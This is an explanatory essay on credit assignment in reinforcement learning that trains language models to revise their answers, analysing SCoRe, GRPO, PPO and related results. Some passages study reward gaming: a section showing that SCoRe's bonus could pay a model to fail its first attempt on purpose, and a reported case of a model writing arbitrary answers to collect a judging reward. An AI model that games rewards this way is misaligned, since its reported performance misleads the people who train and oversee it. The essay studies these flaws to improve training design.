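# Credit assignment across turns when language models learn to revise their answers by reinforcement learning

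## Revision as a sequence of turns, and the reward that has to be divided

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it has written itself. A program or another model scores each output, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is fairly simple when the model gives a single answer to a maths problem. It is harder when the model answers, criticises its answer and then writes a better one, because the score that matters most comes at the end and has to be divided among all three pieces of text.

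Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) cite Minsky (1961) for the term and attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on reward.

### One problem, two attempts

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) gives an example from a model trained at Google DeepMind. The task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The model correctly reduces the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, but then says that 192 leaves remainder 1. The correct remainder is 3, since 192 = 7 · 27 + 3. A fixed instruction then tells the model that its solution might contain an error and asks for a corrected version. In its second attempt, the model replaces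 the 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and answers 3.

That exchange includes no discussion of the mistake, but many training methods add a step for it. The model might write, "The factors are right, but 192 is not one more than a multiple of 7. Redo the last reduction." The exchange then has three turns, where a turn is one complete model output. The wrong solution is an attempt, meaning a turn that contains a full answer. The comment on it is a critique, which judges an attempt or suggests a change without being an answer. The corrected solution is a revision, a later attempt written with the earlier one in view. One sampled exchange, from the problem to the last turn, is a rollout, or trajectory.

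During training, a checker scores the attempts. For maths it compares the final answer with an answer key, and for code it runs unit tests. Kumar and colleagues use a binary reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their checker is not available at test time, so the trained model must work out whether its first attempt contains a mistake, and the instruction to revise is the same whether or not it does.

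This setting, in which the model revises with no outside information, is called intrinsic self-correction. It differs from code repair, where the model may see which tests failed, and from tool use, where it may see an error message. Kumar and colleagues consider the intrinsic setting substantially harder. They attribute some earlier successes with prompting alone to the experimental setup. Some experiments used the true answer during correction, and others began with weak prompts, which made the first attempts needlessly poor and left more room for improvement.

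Credit assignment also depends on whether outside information arrives between turns. When the model receives a test log, a failed program can be useful because its failure gives the model information it can use in the revision. Without outside information, a first attempt can help the revision only through its written reasoning, so there is less reason to reward a wrong one.

### What the checker can and cannot score

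With two attempts and a binary checker, only four outcomes are possible.

| Rollout | First attempt | Revision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | The revision repaired a wrong answer |
| B | 1 | 1 | A right answer stayed right |
| C | 0 | 0 | A wrong answer stayed wrong |
| D | 1 | 0 | The revision spoiled a right answer |

A reward that depends only on the last attempt gives two episodes the same score when their last attempts are equally good, even if the model corrected itself in only one of them.

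Researchers usually measure self-correction by counting these outcomes over a test set. Accuracy at the first attempt is the share of B plus D, and accuracy at the last attempt is the share of A plus B. The net gain from revising is the difference between the two, which equals the share of A minus the share of D. Kumar and colleagues report all of these for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Before any training for self-correction, the model solved 52.6% at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. Revision turned 4.6% of the problems from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong, so the model lost 11.2 points overall and about three in ten of the answers it had first got right.

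The difference in accuracy between attempts can mislead on its own. If A, B, C and D occur equally often, it is zero even though half of the answers have switched between right and wrong. It is also zero for a model that never changes its answers. Kumar and colleagues produced something close to this by fine-tuning on example revisions, some of which started from answers that were already right. Accuracy was 55.0% at both attempts, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They call this behaviour collapse, and it also occurs under reinforcement learning.

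The measured rate of successful revision also depends on whether it is a share of all problems or only of those the model first got wrong. Kumar and colleagues report that, after reinforcement learning, 5.8% of all problems went from wrong to right, and also that the model fixed 14.5% of its incorrect answers. These figures are consistent because the model got 40% of the problems wrong at first, and 5.8 is 14.5% of 40. A stronger first attempt leaves fewer errors to fix, so the share of all problems that go from wrong to right can fall even as the model gets better at fixing its errors.

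No such count exists for critiques, because a critique contains no final answer to compare with the key. A checker can confirm its verdict ("this solution is wrong"), but a critique with the right verdict can still give useless advice. The success of the revision is also an unreliable measure of the critique, since the model may ignore a bad critique and find the answer anyway, or misapply a good one. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls the general problem weak local verifiability: the correctness of an intermediate step is unavailable or available only through a proxy. Of the 42 methods papers in the survey's full-text audit, 32 propose a mechanism to address it, more than for any of the other five difficulties Zhang lists.

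### Tokens as actions, or turns as actions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how an action leads to the next state, and a reward. A model's work on a problem over several turns fits this description in two ways.

In the token-level process, the state is the problem plus the transcript so far, and an action is a single token, which is added to that text to form the next state. In the turn-level process, as *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines it, the state is the full history of earlier turns plus the current query, and an action is the model's entire response to that query. The query may be a user's message, a tool's output or, for revision, the instruction to try again. If there is only one turn, the turn-level process becomes what *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training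 agents, calls a contextual bandit, in which the model makes one choice and receives one reward, and there is no later state for the choice to affect.

Zhang puts a single written solution at roughly 500 tokens for easy maths and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. An exchange of attempt, critique and revision therefore has three actions if each turn counts as one, but perhaps tens of thousands if each token does.

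Token-level and turn-level states also differ in regularity. Within a turn, the token-level state grows by one token at a time. Between turns, it jumps by a whole block that the model did not write, such as a test log. Training code commonly masks those tokens so that only the tokens the model wrote contribute to the update. Li and colleagues argue that, even with masking, a network that predicts future reward must still handle two different kinds of transition. Turn-level states all have the same form, a history that ends in a query.

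Simple probability links the levels. A model produces a turn by producing its tokens in order, so, as *MARSHAL* (2025) writes it for game-playing models, the probability of the turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

π(turn | state) = π(token₁ | state) · π(token₂ | state, token₁) · …

Here π is the policy, the model treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *ATPO* (2026), a method for medical dialogue that follows an earlier design called ArCHer, combines the turn and token levels. Each turn is a macro-action in an upper process, and a lower process generates that turn one token at a time.

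### The policy gradient

Most of the methods for training revision start from the same expression for the direction in which to change the weights. In the form given by Schulman and colleagues in 2015, it is

∇J = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected total reward, and E is an average over rollouts. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. Credit assignment is the problem of choosing Ψₜ, which sets how far to move the weights in that direction, or in the opposite direction if Ψₜ is negative.

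The crudest choice is to credit every action with the total reward of the rollout. Suppose the checker scores both attempts and adds the scores. Rollout D earns 1 for its first attempt and 0 for its revision, a total of 1, so the update makes the revision more probable even though it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Using the return, which counts only the reward from an action onward, removes this mistake. In D, the return is 1 for the first attempt and 0 for the revision. Leaving out earlier rewards loses nothing, because an action cannot have caused a reward that came before it.

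A return of 1 is normal on a problem the model nearly always solves, but better than expected on a hard one. Training therefore subtracts a baseline from the return, which is an estimate of the return expected from that state before the model acts. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The difference estimates the advantage, which is the expected return after the action minus the expected return from the state. A positive advantage means that the action was better than the model's usual behaviour in that state.

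The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step between an action and that reward. With a turn-level discount of 0.9 and a reward only at the end, the first attempt in A has a return of 0.9 and its revision a return of 1. The effect is much larger if each token counts as a step. A discount of 0.99 per token, over a revision of 500 tokens, leaves the first attempt with less than 1% of the final reward. Schulman and colleagues treat the discount as a way to reduce noise that also introduces bias, since it gives less weight to the delayed effects of an action. This bias matters in revision because the delayed effect of the first attempt is what we want to measure.

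The probability of a turn is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. In the plain policy gradient, giving a whole turn the weight Ψ is therefore the same as giving each of its tokens the weight Ψ. The turn-level process updates the same tokens as the token-level one, but requires all tokens in a turn to share the same weight.

### PPO and its value model

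The plain gradient is valid for one small step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from the same batch of samples without letting the policy run away. Their method, PPO, compares the new probability of each sampled action with its probability when the model produced it. Writing ρ for that ratio and  for the estimated advantage, PPO maximises the average of

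min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)  )

where clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε often set to 0.2. For an action with positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the action has become 20% more probable. For one with negative advantage, the incentive stops once it is 20% less probable. The minimum keeps the penalty in force when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without clipping or penalty −0.39, though a single task was responsible for pulling the latter below zero.

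Clipping has different effects at the token and turn levels. If each of a turn's 500 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, no token's ratio comes near the clipping limit, but the ratio for the whole turn is 1.001⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.65, which is well outside it. As a remedy, Li and colleagues mention taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.001 here.

PPO computes its advantages using a value model, a second network trained to predict the return from a given state by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns that follow. The reinforcement learning literature calls this network the critic, but its output is a number that the language model never reads, not a critique.

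Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, turns these predictions into advantages. For each step it computes a surprise,

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is the reward just received plus the predicted value of the new state, minus the predicted value of the old one. The advantage is then a fading sum of this surprise and the later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Rollout A shows the effect of the parameter λ when each turn is a step, there is no discount, and only the last attempt is rewarded. If the value model predicts 0.5 for the problem and 0.3 after the wrong first attempt, the surprise is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for the first attempt and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the revision. With λ = 0, these are the advantages, and the update makes the wrong attempt less probable. With λ = 1, the first attempt's advantage is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, and the update makes it more probable. The first attempt's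 advantage changes sign at a λ of about 0.29.

At λ = 0, the first attempt's advantage depends on the value model's prediction of 0.3, and if that prediction had been 0.6, the wrong attempt would have received a positive advantage. At λ = 1, the advantage no longer depends on that prediction, but it does depend on whether the revision happens to succeed. According to the GAE paper, a λ below 1 adds bias only where the value model is inaccurate, while a λ of 1 avoids that bias but has high variance.

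### GRPO and the group baseline

A value model is expensive. It is typically about as large as the language model, and, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train predictions that are accurate at every token. That paper introduced group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipped objective and drops the value model. For each question the model writes a group of outputs, 64 in the paper's own runs, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of output i is

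Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token of the output receives it. If one output in a group of four is right, it gets about +1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. If three are right, they get +0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success thus counts for more than a common one. Some accounts, Zhang's among them, write the formula without the division.

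GRPO's loss includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. PPO for language models usually subtracts the same penalty from the reward at each token.

This works only when a group contains both right and wrong outputs. If all of them are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the KL term produces a gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. The paper's experiments set such samples aside and update the model only once enough informative ones have accumulated.

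*DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer-grained variant for cases where a separate model scores each reasoning step. It normalises the step scores over the whole group and gives each token the sum of the scores of all steps that end at or after it. If turns replace steps, this sum is a return as defined above, and different turns can receive different credit. According to Li and colleagues, the more common extension to several turns samples whole exchanges, normalises their final rewards, and gives every token in an exchange the same normalised reward. In rollout A, the false claim that 192 leaves remainder 1 would then get the same credit as the revision that corrected it.

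## One final reward shared by every turn

The simplest scheme is the common multi-turn form of GRPO, which uses the last attempt's score to set a single advantage shared by every token the model wrote. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this treats the whole exchange as a single action.

Suppose the model works on one problem four times and produces each of the four rollouts from the earlier table once. Only the revision is scored, so A and B get a reward of 1 while C and D get 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1. The update therefore makes A's wrong first attempt more probable along with its correct revision, and makes D's correct first attempt less probable along with its wrong revision.

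Implementations can compute different advantages when rollouts vary in length. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version that copies each rollout's reward to all of its turns before taking the mean, so longer rollouts count for more. If a right rollout has two turns and a wrong one has six, the mean is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 obtained by counting each rollout once, and the advantages change from +1 and −1 to about +1.73 and −0.58. The versions give the same advantages when every rollout has exactly two attempts.

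### Right on average

The mistakes in A and D don't necessarily ruin training, because the update averages over many rollouts. The outcome depends on how often a given kind of first attempt leads to a correct revision.

The counts that Kumar and colleagues give for Gemini 1.5 Flash before training provide a realistic example. Suppose the model's success rates on a single problem match its averages over the MATH test problems. Its final answer is then right about 41% of the time overall, 70% after a right first attempt, and 10% after a wrong one. A perfect value model would predict 0.41 at the start and either 0.70 or 0.10 after the first attempt. Each turn's own advantage is then the surprise from the GAE formula, without a discount. The table omits the division by the standard deviation, which only rescales the numbers.

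| Rollout | Share of rollouts | First attempt's own advantage | Revision's own advantage | Shared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, then right) | 4.6% | −0.31 | +0.90 | +0.59 |
| B (right, then right) | 36.8% | +0.29 | +0.30 | +0.59 |
| C (wrong, then wrong) | 42.8% | −0.31 | −0.10 | −0.41 |
| D (right, then wrong) | 15.8% | +0.29 | −0.70 | −0.41 |

The shared advantage is the sum of the other two. For a right first attempt, it is +0.59 in B and −0.41 in D. B is more than twice as common as D, so the weighted average is +0.29, which equals the first attempt's own advantage. The same calculation over A and C gives −0.31 for a wrong first attempt.

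For the revision, the shared number is too high by 0.29 after a right first attempt and too low by 0.31 after a wrong one. This does no harm on average either, because the error is the same for every revision the model could have written after a given first attempt, so it cancels as a baseline does.

*RTPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, nevertheless rejects the rollout's advantage as a credit signal for a single turn, because that advantage mixes the turn's contribution with the effects of earlier turns and the luck of later ones. Every row of the table shows this mixing. The objection is correct about individual rollouts but doesn't show that the average is wrong. The paper also finds that the group baseline works well when all G rollouts in a group share the same state before a turn, because the estimate then differs from the turn's true advantage only by a factor of (G − 1)/G. First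 attempts always meet this condition, since they start from the same problem, but revisions usually don't, because each follows a different first attempt.

The mixing adds noise. In the example, the average squared weight on a first attempt is 0.24 with the shared advantage, compared with 0.09 with the attempt's own advantage.

Calling the estimate "right on average" also assumes that only the final answer matters. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, point out that a model rewarded for its final answer gets full reward even if it abandons a correct answer and later returns to it. In their experiments, models trained for accuracy alone did this increasingly often. More rollouts won't correct this, because the estimate is already accurate for the goal the reward defines.

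### Why the noise grows with the number of turns

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls a turn routine if the final reward has the same distribution whatever the model is likely to write there, and critical otherwise. For a coding agent, choosing which file to patch is critical. Once the agent has decided to look at the test failures, it makes little difference whether it runs the whole test suite or reads a cached log.

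At a routine turn, the shared advantage has the same average value, c, for every possible action. The turn's average contribution to the gradient is therefore

E[ Â ∇ log π(a | s) ] = c Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = c ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = c ∇ 1 = 0

Routine turns contribute nothing on average because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. In any one rollout, however, the term Â ∇ log π is not zero, so each routine turn pushes the weights in a direction unrelated to success. If the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine ones accumulate, the expected update stays roughly constant and its variance grows in proportion to the total number of turns. Quadrupling the number of turns then roughly doubles the standard deviation, and keeping it constant would take about four times as many rollouts.

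A perfect value model avoids this because it assigns each routine turn an advantage of zero. Pernot and Retault show that, under their assumptions, its signal-to-noise ratio is higher than the shared advantage's by a factor that grows as 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that are critical. Ignoring constants, the factor is 2 if a quarter of the turns are critical and 10 if 1% are. They tested this in a small artificial environment where they could set ρ exactly, and the formula explained 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range. A real value model makes errors, and the benefit shrinks once those errors are large relative to ρ.

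*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) finds a similar pattern at the level of tokens. The variance of the sum of the tokens' gradient terms grows with the length of the text, as in a random walk, and a single noisy reward multiplies the whole sum. The paper links this to sudden jumps in gradient size, after which training collapses.

With a binary checker, the reward is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25 however many turns come before it. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) warns that the variance of returns can grow exponentially with the length of the interaction, but that can't happen here. The growth in the gradient's variance must instead come from the number of gradient terms that the reward multiplies.

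In the analysis in *SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for social dialogue, PPO's variance still grows with the number of turns, even though PPO uses a value model. GRPO's variance grows more because its group baseline doesn't match the state at each turn, although its disadvantage relative to PPO can grow, stay constant or shrink.

This matters a good deal for agents that take dozens of turns, but probably less for an exchange of two attempts, both of which can change the result. Pernot and Retault conclude that a shared advantage can remain competitive when most turns are critical, and it avoids the need for a value model. Noise is not the cause of the best-known failure in training for revision.

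### Two solutions with the same reward

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what they called standard multi-turn reinforcement learning on revision. They rewarded and trained only the revision, and used a discount of zero, so no reward flowed back to the first attempt. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The model quickly learned to leave its answer unchanged most of the time.

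They explain this by noting that two policies can earn the same reward on the training problems. One learns to correct its mistakes, while the other gives its best answer first and never changes it. A large model can fit the training problems either way, and the reward does not favour correction. Kumar and colleagues say that only correction generalises to new problems. This seems too strong if it means accuracy in general, since training also improved first attempts on test problems, but a model that never changes its answer has no skill at correction to transfer.

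The second policy is also much easier to reach. Before training, revising lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 11.2 points, so copying its first answer would have recovered those points without any ability to find a mistake. To gain as much through better repairs alone, it would have had to repair 15.8% of problems instead of 4.6%. So a reward on the final answer initially teaches the model to keep its first answers.

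Once the model has learned this, the reward does little to reverse it. If nearly every revision the model might write repeats the first answer, then nearly every revision earns the same reward. The revision is then a routine turn in Pernot and Retault's sense, and its expected gradient is close to zero. Training can reinforce a successful correction only if the model happens to produce one, and the model now attempts almost no corrections.

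Sending more reward back to the first attempt did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tried a discount of 0.8 together with a bonus for improvement, and the model still stopped correcting itself. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, used a single final reward with a discount of 1. Their model judges its own attempt and revises only if it judges the attempt wrong. When only the last output was rewarded, the model came to call every attempt correct. It therefore made no revisions, and final accuracy equalled first-attempt accuracy, which kept rising on the training problems. Collapse occurred whether none, part, or all of the reward flowed back to the first attempt, although the models and kinds of exchange differed.

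A shared advantage can give better results when the reward depends on more than the last answer. Abbasloo and Cheng train a model to answer, argue against its answer in a separate context, and then rule on the argument before it answers again. One GRPO advantage covers the first and last answers, but the reward also includes credit for a correct first answer and a correct ruling, and a penalty for abandoning a right answer. When other models challenged the trained model's correct answers, it gave them up less often than three conventionally trained versions did, by an average of 25.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 36.1 on Gemma-2 9B. Its training differed from theirs in both the exchange and the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, but it suggests that sharing one advantage doesn't by itself prevent good results.

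### Training one attempt changes both

In the DeepMind experiment, the update used only the tokens of the revision, yet the first attempt improved as well. Masking a turn therefore does not keep the model's behaviour at that turn fixed. The same weights produce both attempts, and the two are very similar text, so an update that makes good solutions more likely after a failed attempt will probably also make them more likely straight after the problem.

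Training on a single attempt can also improve accuracy after revision. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model this way, first-attempt accuracy reached 61.8%, and training raised accuracy after revision from 41.4% to 59.4%, even though the model had not been trained to revise. Jiang and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where single-attempt training raised accuracy after revision from 52.4% to 62.4%. Training directly on two attempts raised it to 64.0%, so single-attempt training could account for 10 of the 11.6 points gained. If a report gives only the accuracy of the last attempt before and after training, readers can easily mistake better answering for better revision.

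Penalties spread between turns in a similar way. To prevent collapse, Kumar and colleagues begin with a phase that trains the revision while using a penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that this method failed on small models. It suggests that because these models rarely change their answers much when they revise, a penalty on the first attempt also constrains the nearly identical revision. The reward then has little room to change anything, and training collapses.

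### How often the model still changes its answer

Collapse is easiest to see in the answer-change ratio, the share of rollouts in which the revision gives a different final answer from the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues, who used a plain policy gradient, saw this ratio fall quickly during training under the standard method. Jiang and colleagues saw the same sharp fall when they used PPO with a value model to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct directly on two attempts. The decline therefore does not depend on one algorithm.

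A lower ratio can have good causes. A model that gets more problems right on its first attempt has fewer answers to correct, and one that used to change right answers to wrong ones should make fewer changes. But first-attempt accuracy in the Qwen run ended at 62.1%, so the model still had wrong answers to fix on nearly four problems in ten.

The collapse was also incomplete. Revising still raised accuracy by 1.9 points in that run, to 64.0%, whereas it had lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 0.8. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, direct two-attempt training gave 33.3% on the first attempt and 35.4% after revision. Adding a third attempt during training raised Qwen's final accuracy by only half a point. Jiang and colleagues also re-implemented DeepMind's remedy. It slowed the fall in the answer-change ratio, but Qwen's accuracies of 61.9% before revision and 63.9% after were almost the same as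 without it, so changing more answers did not produce more net correction.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewards change directly. It gives a wrong second attempt 0.1 points if the answer differs from the first, and nothing if it is the same. This discourages plain copying, but it also gives 0.1 points for replacing a right answer with a wrong one, although keeping the right answer would receive 1.

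### Supervised training on corrections

An alternative is to train the model to imitate examples of good revisions. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. For STaR, an earlier method for fine-tuning a model on its own successes, they kept only sampled exchanges in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. For Pair-SFT, they built artificial exchanges by pairing a wrong solution to a problem with a right one. They then repeated both with added examples in which a right answer stayed right.

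| Training data | First attempt | After revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

STaR's training examples all began with a wrong answer, and the trained model changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which both the first and the revised answer were right fixed most of this problem, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. In Pair-SFT, the same addition caused the complete behaviour collapse described earlier. Supervised training helped mostly because the models changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, and they corrected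 hardly any more errors. The fine-tuned models also edited their text far less than the original model did, and often made no edits at all.

Supervised training has a second problem, which Kumar and colleagues call distribution shift. The training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. During Pair-SFT training, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts, including attempts at problems held out from training, but it got worse at correcting its own first attempts.

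The coding results show the same split. Pair-SFT raised the model's success rate at repairing a fixed set of another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, revising its own programs lowered the trained model's accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas revision had raised the original model's accuracy by 3 points.

Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch because the model trains on its own latest attempts. *S²R* (2025) therefore uses supervised examples only to get the model to start checking and correcting its answers, and leaves the rest to reinforcement learning. The model can still learn the second solution, which is to answer once and change nothing. To discourage this, Kumar and colleagues added the training phase that keeps first attempts close to the base model's, and then a bonus for revisions that turn a wrong answer into a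 right one.

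## Rewarding each attempt and rewarding improvement

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), trains the model in two stages, with a different reward in each. Below, r₁ and r₂ are the checker's scores for the first attempt and the revision, each 0 or 1.

### SCoRe's two stages

Stage I maximises the average of

r₂ − β₂ · KL(model's first attempts ‖ base model's first attempts)

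Only the revision earns a reward. The first attempt is subject to a KL penalty with a weight β₂ of 0.1 for maths and 0.25 for code. SCoRe also uses an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, so the weight on the first attempt's penalty is 10 times as large for maths and 25 times as large for code.

The penalty limits the reward the model can get by repeating its first answer. If the penalty holds first-attempt accuracy at the base model's 52.6%, a revision that always repeats the first answer gets an average reward of 0.526, and the model can only get more by correcting wrong answers. In standard training this limit keeps rising, because the first attempt improves along with the revision. Kumar and colleagues concede that holding back the first attempt may look counterproductive, since a better first attempt should lead to a better revision. They do it so that Stage II starts from a model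 that still tries different answers when it revises.

Stage II rewards both attempts, using r₁ + r₂ and the weak KL penalty on each. This sum could still lead to behaviour collapse, because a model that answers well and then repeats itself scores 2. The revision's reward therefore includes a bonus,

α (r₂ − r₁)

which is +α for a repair, −α for a spoiled answer and zero when correctness doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1 and use 10 for both maths and code. In some experiments they also feed the model first attempts written by the base model and train it to revise those. They say this helps a good deal when training data is limited.

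### When failing first pays

The two rewards and the bonus add up to

r₁ + r₂ + α (r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α) r₁ + (1 + α) r₂

For any α above 1, r₁ has a negative weight. The totals for the four kinds of rollout are as follows.

| Rollout | r₁ | r₂ | Total with α = 2 | Total with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, then right) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| B (right, then right) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C (wrong, then wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
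| D (right, then wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −9 |

If training credits the total reward to the first attempt, a model that can already solve a problem gets more reward by writing a wrong answer first and then the right one.

Ordinary mistakes are less profitable, because a wrong first attempt usually makes a right revision less likely. Let p be the chance of a right revision after a right first attempt, and q the chance after a wrong one. A right first attempt has the higher expected total only if

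p − q > (α − 1) / (α + 1)

For Gemini 1.5 Flash before training, p was about 0.70 and q about 0.10, a difference of 0.60. The threshold is 0.33 for α = 2 and 0.82 for α = 10, so on average α = 2 would favour right first attempts and α = 10 would favour wrong ones. The break-even point is at about α = 4. These figures describe the model's mistakes before training, but training could reinforce errors that are easy to undo. For those errors q is close to p, and any α above 1 favours wrong first attempts.

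SCoRe avoids this problem because all the experiments used a turn-level discount of zero, as Kumar and colleagues state in an appendix. The first attempt therefore receives only r₁, which is 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bonus affects only the revision's tokens.

With a discount γ above zero, the first attempt's return is

(1 − γα) r₁ + γ (1 + α) r₂

and the incentive to fail first appears once γα is greater than 1. With α = 10, that means any discount above 0.1. The test with a discount of 0.8, in which the model still collapsed, used α = 1. That leaves r₁ with a weight of +0.2, so the reward still favoured right first attempts and the result says little about deliberate failure.

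Jiang and colleagues may have observed a related failure in PAG, whose model judges its own first attempt. In one experiment they removed the reward for a correct first attempt and credited that attempt with the reward for a correct judgement instead. They say this gave the model an incentive to write arbitrary first answers, call them wrong and collect the reward for judging correctly, while accuracy after revision rose as usual. Their account is inconsistent, however, because they report both that the model almost always judged its answers to be wrong and that the share of wrong answers it identified fell to zero.

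### What the bonus does to the revision

By the time the model writes its revision, r₁ is fixed. The revision's reward is

r₂ + α (r₂ − r₁) = (1 + α) r₂ − α r₁

and the term −α r₁ is the same for every revision the model could write after that first attempt. It therefore acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. With α = 10, a revision that follows a wrong attempt earns 11 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After a right attempt, it earns 1 or −10. The difference is 11 in both cases.

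With a discount of zero, the bonus has the same average effect as multiplying the revision's reward by 11, so it doesn't make repairing a wrong answer more important than preserving a right one. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as emphasising only the transitions that change an answer's correctness. This is true of individual rollouts, since a repair earns 11 and a preserved right answer earns 1, but the revision can't affect whether the first answer was right.

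It does change the balance between the attempts. The revision's reward now counts 11 times as much as the first attempt's, and the KL penalty on the revision is weaker relative to that reward. Multiplying r₂ by 11 would have the same effect on average, but the paper's ablations don't include that comparison.

### The term that shaping theory would add

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

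γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discount (γ = 1), the intermediate potentials cancel, so the sum of these rewards over a rollout is the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is zero, the sum depends only on the starting state, which no action can change.

SCoRe's bonus resembles this formula with a potential of α times the latest attempt's score. Because the potential starts at 0, the formula would add α r₁ to the first attempt's reward and α (r₂ − r₁) to the revision's. SCoRe includes only the revision's part. Adding the missing α r₁ makes the total r₁ + (1 + α) r₂, so with α = 2 the four rollouts receive 3, 4, 0 and 1. Getting both attempts right is now the best outcome, even if the first attempt is rewarded with the whole total.

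This still gives the revision extra weight. To leave the best policy unchanged in every case, the potential must return to zero at the end, which subtracts another α r₂. The totals are then 1, 2, 0 and 1, the same as without a bonus. Such shaping can change when the model receives a reward, and so may speed up learning, but it can't give a repaired answer a higher total reward than an answer that was right from the start.

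### What SCoRe gained

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths and Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They tested the coding model on HumanEval. The table gives shares of all test problems.

| Test and model | First attempt | After revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
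| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, SCoRe's main effect was to stop the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. The net effect of revising went from −11.2 points to +4.4, an improvement of 15.6. Of those points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, although the share of wrong answers that the model fixed rose more clearly, from 9.5% to 14.5%.

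The coding result is better evidence that the model learned to correct its mistakes. After training, revising raised accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 before. Correcting more wrong first attempts accounts for 7.3 points of that 9.2-point increase. First-attempt accuracy fell by 1.3 points, or two of HumanEval's 164 problems, which is too few to suggest that the model was failing deliberately. On MATH, first-attempt accuracy rose.

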